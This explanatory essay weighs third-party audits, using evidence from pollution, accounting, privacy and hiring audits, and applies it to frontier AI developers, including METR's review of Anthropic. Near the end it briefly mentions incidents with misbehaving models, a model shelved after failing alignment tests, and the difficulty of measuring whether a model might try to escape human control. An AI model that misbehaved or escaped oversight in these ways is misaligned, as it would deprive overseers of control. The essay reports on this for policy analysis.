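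New York could make a missing audit evidence of a violation by no longer letting employers decide whether the law covers their tools. Wright and colleagues propose defining a hiring tool by its purpose, so that any software that scores or ranks applicants needs an audit, regardless of how the employer says it uses the result. Gerchick and colleagues would require employers to register an audit with the city before using a tool. With both changes, an employer that used scoring software without a registered audit would be breaking the law, and an inspector could establish this without knowing how much weight the employer gave the score. The department could also see from its register whose audit had expired.

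A pass mark is more contentious. Wright and colleagues suggest a minimum impact ratio, even if the exact number is arbitrary, because the law currently attaches no direct consequence to a damaging result, which brings only embarrassment and the risk of a lawsuit. But a minimum of 0.8 would give employers and vendors a stronger reason to look for data that produces 0.81. They could choose a favorable period, pool their records with those of a fairer employer or leave out applicants whose race is unknown. Legislators would therefore have to set rules on data before choosing the minimum. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors explain how they combined the data, measure disparities at the cut-offs employers use and show how far missing information could change the results.

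Requiring employers to post audit reports also doesn't ensure that people can find them or that old reports stay available. The Cornell students often failed to find a report in their 30 minutes, after clicking through an average of 19 pages. Some employers posted their second audit at the same web address as the first, which erased the only public record of the earlier results. A central archive of reports in a standard format would solve both problems at little cost. It would help researchers and regulators more than applicants, who still could not tell whether a human recruiter would treat them better. Wright and colleagues propose that employers also report selection rates for the human alternative.

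Despite their criticisms, Wright and colleagues defend Local Law 144 as a first step. They see its main benefit as making employers measure what their tools do, which leads some to decide they don't need them. One employer told them it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York City. The law also created work for at least 11 audit firms, and the Comptroller could expose weak enforcement only because there were published audits to check. The EU's auditors likewise had to work out methods for duties that no one had audited before. On this argument, it is unfair to judge a new kind of audit by its first year.

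The second year of audits was not clearly better than the first. Gerchick and colleagues found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 with a report from 2024. Almost all of the 13 pairs used the same auditor and type of data in both years, and some appeared to reuse data from the same period. It is also unknown whether the law has made hiring fairer. An employer that gives up a biased tool may replace it with a more biased recruiter, whose decisions no law requires anyone to audit.

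## Evidence from other industries on whether audits deter failures

Older audit regimes have produced better data than New York City's hiring audits. An audit can affect a failure in three ways, and studies often measure one effect but draw conclusions about another.

Suppose an engineer is about to release one of the 240 updates without testing it. If the engineer tests it after all because an auditor will check, the audit has prevented a failure. If the update goes out in March and an auditor finds the gap in April, before anyone misuses the model, the audit has detected the failure early. If nobody acts on the auditor's report until a victim's lawyer reads it in September, the audit has only recorded the failure for assigning blame later.

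Each effect needs its own kind of data:

| Effect | Data that would show it |
|---|---|
| Prevention | The true failure rate in similar companies with and without the audit, measured by someone other than the auditor |
| Early detection | A list of known failures, with the dates when each one began, when the auditor reported it and when the public found out |
| Documentation | What happened after a failure to companies whose auditors had warned of it, compared with companies whose auditors had not |

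*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reports that the share of US companies whose auditors found their internal controls ineffective fell from 16.9% in 2005 to 2.4% in 2010. Companies may have repaired their controls, or auditors may have stopped reporting the faults. Either would lower the number of reported problems, so that number can't be used to tell them apart.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

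The best evidence on whether audits prevent failures comes from an experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat, India. Since 1996, the state's most polluting factories have needed a yearly environmental audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. An audit cost about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), less than the cost of taking and analysing all the required samples, and some auditors had apparently not taken them.

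Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to change the system for some factories. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories, and randomly chose 233 for a new arrangement that ran through 2009 and 2010:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
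- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to retake 20% of the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The other 240 plants kept hiring their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the engineers also retook readings at some of these plants without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of plants above the legal limit, but 59% of the engineers' readings were above it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of the engineers'. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings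 as compliant.

The new arrangement cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants with assigned auditors also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the normal spread between readings. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could have been due to chance.

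Duflo and colleagues trace this pattern to the regulator's penalties. When its own inspectors found a plant polluting at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off the plant's power over 70% of the time, but it did so less than 10% of the time for plants less than 50% over the limit. Better audits therefore seem to have prevented pollution mainly where an honest report was likely to lead to a severe penalty.

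The evidence that pollution fell is weaker than the evidence on false reports. A few plants in the comparison group had extremely high readings, and the estimated reduction falls to 0.11 standard deviations if the top 1% of readings are capped. The researchers believe the extreme readings were genuine, since those plants had long records of violations. They tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show whether random assignment would have worked without the repeat visits. Reported pollution jumped when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect.

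All 473 plants were supposed to be audited, so the experiment compared good audits with bad ones and did not test the effect of having audits at all. Bad audits may have differed little from no audits, because the regulator trusted the old reports so little that it barely reviewed them. About 30% of plants submitted no report in a typical year, and the new system did not significantly change that share.

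### Sarbanes-Oxley before and after

No one has run a comparable experiment on financial audits. Coates and Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concluded that financial reporting had probably improved since 2002, but that research had not established how much of the improvement the act caused.

For example, companies became less likely to raise their reported profits through accruals, which are accounting estimates such as how many customers will fail to pay. Some instead cut discretionary spending or changed other real decisions to meet a profit target. A study that looked only at accruals would have overstated how much profit manipulation the law prevented.

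Before-and-after comparisons are weak evidence of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's effect because much else changed at the same time. Enron and WorldCom had just collapsed, which frightened executives and investors regardless of what Congress did. The stock exchanges tightened their own rules, and the SEC got a larger budget and pursued bigger companies. The act covered nearly every large public company, so researchers had no comparable group of unaffected companies. Better detection can also make financial reporting appear to get worse. Restatements, in which a company corrects accounts it has already published, rose sharply after the act before falling again, and Coates and Srinivasan attribute most of the rise to greater vigilance.

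Two studies found that American companies invested less than British or Canadian ones after 2002, and wrongly attributed this to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed that year. Later research found that the decline had begun by 1999 and was similar among small companies that did not yet have to comply with section 404, which requires reports on internal controls.

### Companies on either side of a threshold

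Companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands could delay compliance with section 404, which makes a better comparison possible. A company with $74 million is probably much like one with $76 million, so a difference between companies just below and just above the threshold is more likely to be due to the law. The method fails if companies deliberately stay below the threshold.

Iliev's *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (2010) used this threshold and found that compliance made companies report their earnings more conservatively. According to Coates and Srinivasan, it also raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company in the sample. On balance, compliance reduced the market value of small companies. These results cover the first, most expensive version of the rules and provide little evidence about large companies, whose audits cost much less relative to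 their size.

A drop in a company's share price also doesn't prove that an audit law does more harm than good. The price reflects what the company's shareholders expect to gain or lose, but some of the benefits of preventing fraud go to lenders, employees and honest competitors.

Exempting companies from the auditor's part of section 404 has costs too. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of them wrongly reported that their controls were effective, and the paper estimated that leaving the faults unrepaired lowered their operating performance by $719 million in total. Their failure to disclose the faults also delayed a $935 million fall in their market value. That fall is not an additional loss to society, because it would have happened anyway,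 and the delay mostly hurt people who bought the shares at too high a price. The $719 million alone exceeds the savings, which suggests that auditors prevent some losses by making managers confront faults they would otherwise ignore.

More recent figures give less support for requiring an auditor's attestation. The Government Accountability Office's *Sarbanes-Oxley Act* (2025) reports that an average of 2.5% of small exempt companies issued a material restatement each year from 2014 to 2016, compared with 2.7% of medium-sized companies that needed the attestation. Newly listed "emerging growth" companies, which are also exempt, had a rate of 4%, but they are younger and might make more mistakes under any rules. Comparisons of companies near the $75 million threshold, covering years up to 2015, also found no clear gain in reliability. The act may have prevented more misreporting in its early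 years than it does now, or the early gains may have been partly due to the scandals.

### Warnings before a failure

When a company restates its accounts, researchers can check whether its earlier reports disclosed the weak controls behind the errors. Rice and Weber (2011), in *How Effective is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied companies that restated their accounts and had weak controls when they made the original errors. Only 32.4% had reported a material weakness at the time, and that share was falling. The others had said that their controls were effective, and their auditors had agreed.

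Incentives seem to explain part of this. Companies were less likely to report a weakness if they needed to raise money or paid their auditor more for other services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more work or if the auditor or management had recently changed.

The 32.4% probably understates how well auditors detect weaknesses. If an auditor found a weakness and the company fixed it in time, there was no restatement, so the company was not in the sample. Rice and Weber acknowledge that their results may not apply to companies whose weak controls did not lead to restatements.

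A later study that GAO cites compared 53 companies that restated their accounts with 53 that did not. Auditors had criticised the controls of 34% of the first group but only about 6% of the second, so their warnings were informative. They were still a poor guide to whether any one company would restate. If these rates held for 1,000 companies and 27 of them restated, auditors would have warned of weak controls at nine of the 27 and at about 55 of the rest. Only about one warning in seven would precede a restatement, though some of the other warnings might have prompted companies to fix their controls.

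Auditors have become better at finding fraud, or at least more willing to report it. Their share of all detected frauds at public companies rose from 6% before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act to 24% afterwards, according to research that Coates and Srinivasan describe. But nobody knows how many frauds went undetected. Auditors gave little warning of the 2008 financial crisis. Deloitte issued a clean report on the investment bank Bear Stearns on 28 January, and the bank failed on 14 March. Investors who bet on falling share prices identified the weak banks better than auditors did.

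### Facebook's privacy assessments

Compulsory assessments also missed a failure at Facebook. In 2012 the company settled FTC charges that it had misled users about their privacy. The FTC's order required Facebook to run a privacy programme and have an outside professional assess it every two years for 20 years, and Facebook hired PwC to do the assessments.

A personality quiz app collected data on up to 87 million Facebook users, mostly in 2014, and its developer passed data to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. Only about 300,000 people had installed the app, but Facebook's rules at the time also let apps collect information about users' friends, so much of the collection was allowed. Passing the data on broke Facebook's rules, but the company did little to check how developers used the data they collected.

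PwC repeatedly found Facebook's privacy controls effective, including in its assessment for February 2015 to February 2017, although Facebook had learned from a newspaper report in December 2015 that user data had been transferred to Cambridge Analytica. Most of the public heard about the transfer from journalists in March 2018. The FTC then investigated, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that included violating the FTC's 2012 order.

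The assessments therefore neither prevented the failure nor gave the public early warning of it, and they may have made matters worse by reassuring the FTC. The privacy lawyer Megan Gray argued in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018) that such assessments could rest largely on the company's own assertions and were much weaker than the word "audit" suggests. The FTC's 2019 order corrected some of these weaknesses by requiring the assessor to gather and test evidence independently and by letting the FTC approve or remove the assessor.

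This is a single case, and it is well known because the assessments failed. Any harm that similar orders prevented at other companies would not have made the news.

### Penalties for companies that gave warning

Disclosing a weakness beforehand can hurt a company. The American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404* summarises a 2015 study by Rice, Weber and Wu of 659 companies that restated their accounts between 2004 and 2010. Of these, 134 had disclosed a material weakness before restating and 525 had not.

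The 134 fared worse afterwards despite their candour. They were about 6% more likely to face action by the SEC and 5% to 10% more likely to face a class action, and their top managers were 15% to 26% more likely to leave. These estimates account for the size of the errors, how long they had lasted and how the stock market reacted. The pattern also held for companies that appeared to have misstated their accounts deliberately.

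This is probably because managers who have disclosed a weakness can't later claim they didn't know about it. Documentation therefore worked well as evidence for regulators and plaintiffs, but it gave managers a reason to keep quiet, which makes early detection less likely. Lawmakers could change this by punishing a failure to disclose more severely than the weakness itself, but the study found no sign that the SEC was doing so.

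### Which auditors find more

The results of an audit also depend on who does it. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world. Auditors checked each supplier against a code of conduct on matters such as pay, hours and safety. They reported fewer violations if:

- someone on the team had audited that supplier before;
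- the team had less experience or training;
- the team was all male;
- the supplier paid for the audit instead of the buyer.

The finding about payment agrees with the Gujarat experiment, but the evidence is weaker. Nobody assigned these auditors at random, and suppliers that pay for their own audits may differ from those that do not. The data also include only what auditors wrote down. If an auditor returns to a factory and reports fewer violations, the auditor may have become too friendly with the managers, or the factory may have fixed its problems.

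Finding more violations does not necessarily improve conditions for workers. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) say it is unclear whether the codes and monitoring that companies adopt to protect their reputations can raise labour standards. They found that improvement was more likely under certain conditions, so monitoring alone should not be expected to raise standards.

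### How far the results carry over to AI

The Gujarat result on honesty should apply fairly well to AI, because a developer that chooses and pays its auditor creates the same conflict of interest. Random assignment could work even with only three or four qualified audit firms, as long as the developer could not reject the firm assigned to it. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn a client's business, which would suit AI. The factory research suggests that auditors may become more lenient over these longer assignments, so repeat checks by a different team would matter more.

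Those checks would be harder for AI. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant and a standard way to measure it, so two engineers could compare their readings. Two AI auditors can compare release logs in much the same way, but they may disagree about whether a misuse test was hard enough. Rechecks would therefore probably improve reports about missing tests sooner than reports about whether a model is safe.

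The pollution result may not hold in Illinois. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's power, while the largest AI companies could earn back a $1 million fine in minutes. An honest audit in Illinois might inform the public without changing what the developer does.

The Sarbanes-Oxley findings are more useful for predicting how AI audits could go wrong than for estimating any benefit. AI auditors have less settled criteria than accountants, so they will probably miss at least as many weaknesses. Their warnings will also look less reliable if failures are rarer. If the rates were still 34% and 6% but only one company in 1,000 had a serious failure, about one warning in 170 would come before a failure. The other warnings could still describe real faults, but a developer could easily dismiss them as false alarms. Share prices would be an even worse measure of the law's value for AI than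 for accounting, because most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be shareholders.

Showing whether AI audits prevent catastrophes will be very difficult. Suppose there are five large developers, each with a 5% chance of a serious failure in any year, and audits cut that chance in half. A standard statistical test would need about 900 company-years with audits and another 900 without them to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Five audited developers would take 180 years to accumulate 900 company-years. Ten years without a failure at any of the five would be weak evidence that audits work, since the chance of such a run would be about 8% without audits and 28% with them.

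Smaller failures are common enough to study. If each of the five developers released 240 updates a year, there would be 1,200 releases to check for missing tests, late approvals and unrecorded changes. A regulator could have a second team recheck a random 20% of the auditors' findings, as in Gujarat, and learn within a year or two how often auditors miss or hide a skipped test. Releases from one developer tend to share the same faults, so the 1,200 releases would provide less information than 1,200 independent observations. Brundage and colleagues recommend that AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers pay for public assessments of audit quality. That money could fund such checks before any law requires them.

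## Audited deployment compared with deployment on trust

No US law requires an outside audit of a frontier developer before 2028, so customers and officials still rely largely on what developers tell them about new models. Some developers have tested their models carefully, held some back and invited outsiders to examine them. An audit requirement is worth its cost only if it adds something to these precautions.

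### One release, followed twice

Suppose the developer with 240 updates a year finishes a major new model in March. The developer has promised in its published framework not to release any model that gives dangerous help on more than 1% of misuse prompts. The new model gives such help on 3%. A rival is about to launch, so the executives release the new model anyway and describe its results as "in line with our standards" in a public safety report.

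| Step | On the developer's assurances | With a yearly audit |
|---|---|---|
| The test team finds the 3% | Only staff know, and nobody outside can check | Only staff know, but the developer will need a dated record to show the auditor |
| Executives decide to release | Only they can stop it | Only they can stop it, but they know an auditor may read the decision |
| The developer publishes its safety report | Readers know what the developer chose to write | Readers know no more, but the auditor can later compare the report with the test record |
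| January comes | Nobody outside looks | The auditor finds the 3%, reports a deviation and signs the report |
| Someone misuses the model | The victim must sue to learn what the developer knew, and the record may be gone | The victim and the attorney general can start from the audit report |

The model reaches users in March with or without an audit requirement. Where an audit is required, the auditor arrives ten months later and has no power to stop a release. If a criminal misuses the model in September, the requirement could have prevented this only if the prospect of an audit had changed the executives' decisions in March.

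Audited deployment and deployment on trust differ more in who can be held accountable afterwards. On trust alone, the developer's framework is a public promise, and if the developer breaks it, a victim or regulator has to rely on general law on negligence or deceptive claims. Under the Illinois act, the state can fine the developer for breaching its own framework, and a lead auditor who overlooked the 3% has signed the report that omits it.

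### Disclosure without an audit

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, fall between audited deployment and deployment on trust. Like Illinois, both states require large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents, and both ban false statements about catastrophic risk. Neither requires an independent audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine notes.

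Under either law, the developer in the example breaks its framework when it releases the model and probably breaks the ban on misleading statements when it describes the results. But the attorney general sees only the description, and neither law gives anyone outside the company a way to discover that it is misleading, so enforcement depends on an accident or on an employee who comes forward. California's law protects such employees, while New York's has no whistleblower provisions.

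The RAISE Act included an audit requirement when New York's legislature first passed it, but the requirement was removed during months of negotiation strongly influenced by industry, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights. In Illinois, trade groups including NetChoice and the Chamber of Progress argued that audits were premature because there were no certified auditors, settled methods or agreed safety standards. The Center replies that the 2028 start date leaves time to develop them, and that an auditor doesn't need agreed safety benchmarks to check whether a developer kept its own promises. The second reply is stronger, but it holds only if the promises are as specific as the 1% limit in the example.

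### Federal assessments by agreement

On 1 June 2026 the White House issued an executive order titled "Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security", in which it promised a system of voluntary assessments. According to MLex, critics were complaining by September that the administration kept the details private.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since developers could train their models to pass a published test. But officials could still publish the terms of the assessments. Until they do, outsiders can't tell which developers take part, what happens after a bad result, or whether a developer can release a model before the assessors have finished.

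The last point can decide whether an assessment matters. The day after the order, OpenAI proposed a federal framework with mandatory testing by the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank that annotated the proposal, points out that CAISI could not block a release and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. Understaffing at CAISI would therefore not delay a release. Anthropic's proposal, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse a release.

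On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force. Without legal force, a company can break its promise to the president and skip its audit without violating any law.

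### The record of voluntary restraint

Developers sometimes hold back models or slow training voluntarily. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). The same month, Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after a series of incidents with misbehaving models. In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment.

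No law required any of this, and no outsider could have ordered it as quickly. But a company can withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did in February 2026 when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. Critics cited that decision in a November statement organised by the Center for AI Safety. The training delay may also have little effect. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026), by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

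The public also hears mostly about the restraint that companies announce. OpenAI's decision revealed one model that fell short and was not released, but not how many others fell short on some test and were released anyway. An auditor with the release log and the test records could count both groups.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues tried to measure how well 16 companies kept eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was only a little over 50%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

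A company with excellent security for its weights would still get a zero if it had published nothing about that security, because the researchers could score only what companies had made public. Researchers looking for New York City's hiring audits had the same difficulty.

### METR at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026, the non-profit evaluator METR carried out the most revealing invited review so far. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants public accountability but can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious actors or competitors. Anthropic therefore began giving METR access similar to an employee's.

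According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed staff about 15 times and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

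Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI's contribution to the research accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It called both figures very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 or 3 times.

The review also showed that Anthropic's public account of how much AI had sped up its research differed from its private one. In its public August risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the version METR read, the company's central estimate was just below two, and the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's main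 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about a doubling. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic stated in an amended stock-market filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected of future models rather than what it had observed. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports that the company had already warned investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, so METR may not have caused the change.

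Readers can't check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the material could help other developers go faster.

The public evidence is mainly a trend in benchmark scores. In its main analysis, METR estimated that progress had sped up by a factor of 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the scores gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. Readers with only the public evidence therefore can't rule out that progress has barely accelerated. METR's firmer conclusion depends on documents that only METR and Anthropic have seen.

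In November, a committee of the British Parliament asked Anthropic about the redactions. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), replied on 4 December that the company could not provide the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company was still assessing.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that METR was too small and too close to Anthropic, and had no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. The November findings are decent evidence that these ties did not make METR lenient, but they don't answer Gyges's objection about authority. Anthropic could decline individual requests for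 information, and METR neither sought nor received access to test the unreleased models.

The terms improved over the year. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was a smaller review in October, based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto its publication but made no redactions. By November, METR had the right to tell readers that Anthropic had redacted something and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material.

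### What a mandate would have changed

If the Illinois audit duty had applied in 2026, Anthropic could not have declined the review or ended it early. The biggest difference is probably that its largest competitors would have needed audits too, because METR's estimate covers one company, and the speed-up fell to 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. Nobody outside OpenAI or Google can say whether a similar investigation there would find the same acceleration.

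An Illinois auditor would also have had a legal right to the evidence it needed, and a court could have ordered Anthropic to produce the full report. The attorney general could have asked whether "not yet by a factor of 2" was misleading. Anthropic would probably have had a good defence, because its private central estimate was below two.

The public version of the METR report might have looked much the same if the report had been compulsory. Illinois lets developers redact trade secrets, which is close to the reason Anthropic gave, and they may redact the state's copy too. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress subpoena the full report, and officials might need similar powers to see all of a compulsory one. Under the pending FRONTIER Act, the government would instead get an assessor's reports directly.

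A compliance auditor might also have checked only whether Anthropic followed its framework, including the threshold, and could have relied on the company's own estimates. METR made its own estimate of how fast the company was moving. It also published within 12 weeks of the risk report, while a yearly audit could have taken much longer.

### The case for trust, and the replies

A developer can hold back a model on the day its own tests go badly, whereas METR needed 11 weeks to study one subject. At double the old pace, a company makes progress in those 11 weeks that used to take about five months. This is a good reason not to make every release wait for a full audit, but it has less force against the Illinois law, which doesn't require any release to wait.

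Cost is a weaker objection. METR's team spent about 27 person-weeks on its review, so reviewing five developers this way every year would take fewer than three full-time people. A full audit would need several times as many, which companies of this size can easily afford. The shortage of people who can do the work is a harder problem, and a mandate might move some of them from open research questions to checking release logs. In time, compulsory audits should draw more people into the field, as the NYU Stern Center expects.

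Evidence supports the argument from candour. In a May review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions. Anthropic responded by giving METR much more access. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the August report with revealing alarming facts that the company did not have to disclose. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security commentator's reading of the document, describes one of them, an eleven-month gap in a classifier, which is a filter meant to block dangerous uses.

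A company that expects its audit report to turn up in court may well write less down. American companies that admitted weak controls before restating their accounts fared worse than those that kept quiet, and AI developers' lawyers will know this. But voluntary candour depends on the company's goodwill. Anthropic also took eleven months to notice the gap in its filter. A yearly audit on a random date would have had about an 11 in 12 chance of falling within that period, though the auditor would also have had to test the filter to find the gap.

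Deployment on trust also has the advantage that nobody can mistake it for certification. Cotra, who works at METR, worries that people talk about "verifying" and "auditing" AI systems in ways the science can't yet support. Companies rarely make structured safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A clean audit opinion on that question could persuade a hospital or a government to rely on a model that nobody understands well enough.

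However, developers' own safety reports can also create false comfort, with less evidence to support it. Brundage and colleagues add that developers can already influence the scope, timing and publication of the outside assessments they commission, so a favorable selection may reassure the public. Legislators could avoid much of this false comfort by limiting compulsory audit opinions to facts an auditor can establish, such as whether the model released in March had failed its test. Reviewers like METR could continue to investigate questions that have no agreed method and publish their answers as estimates.
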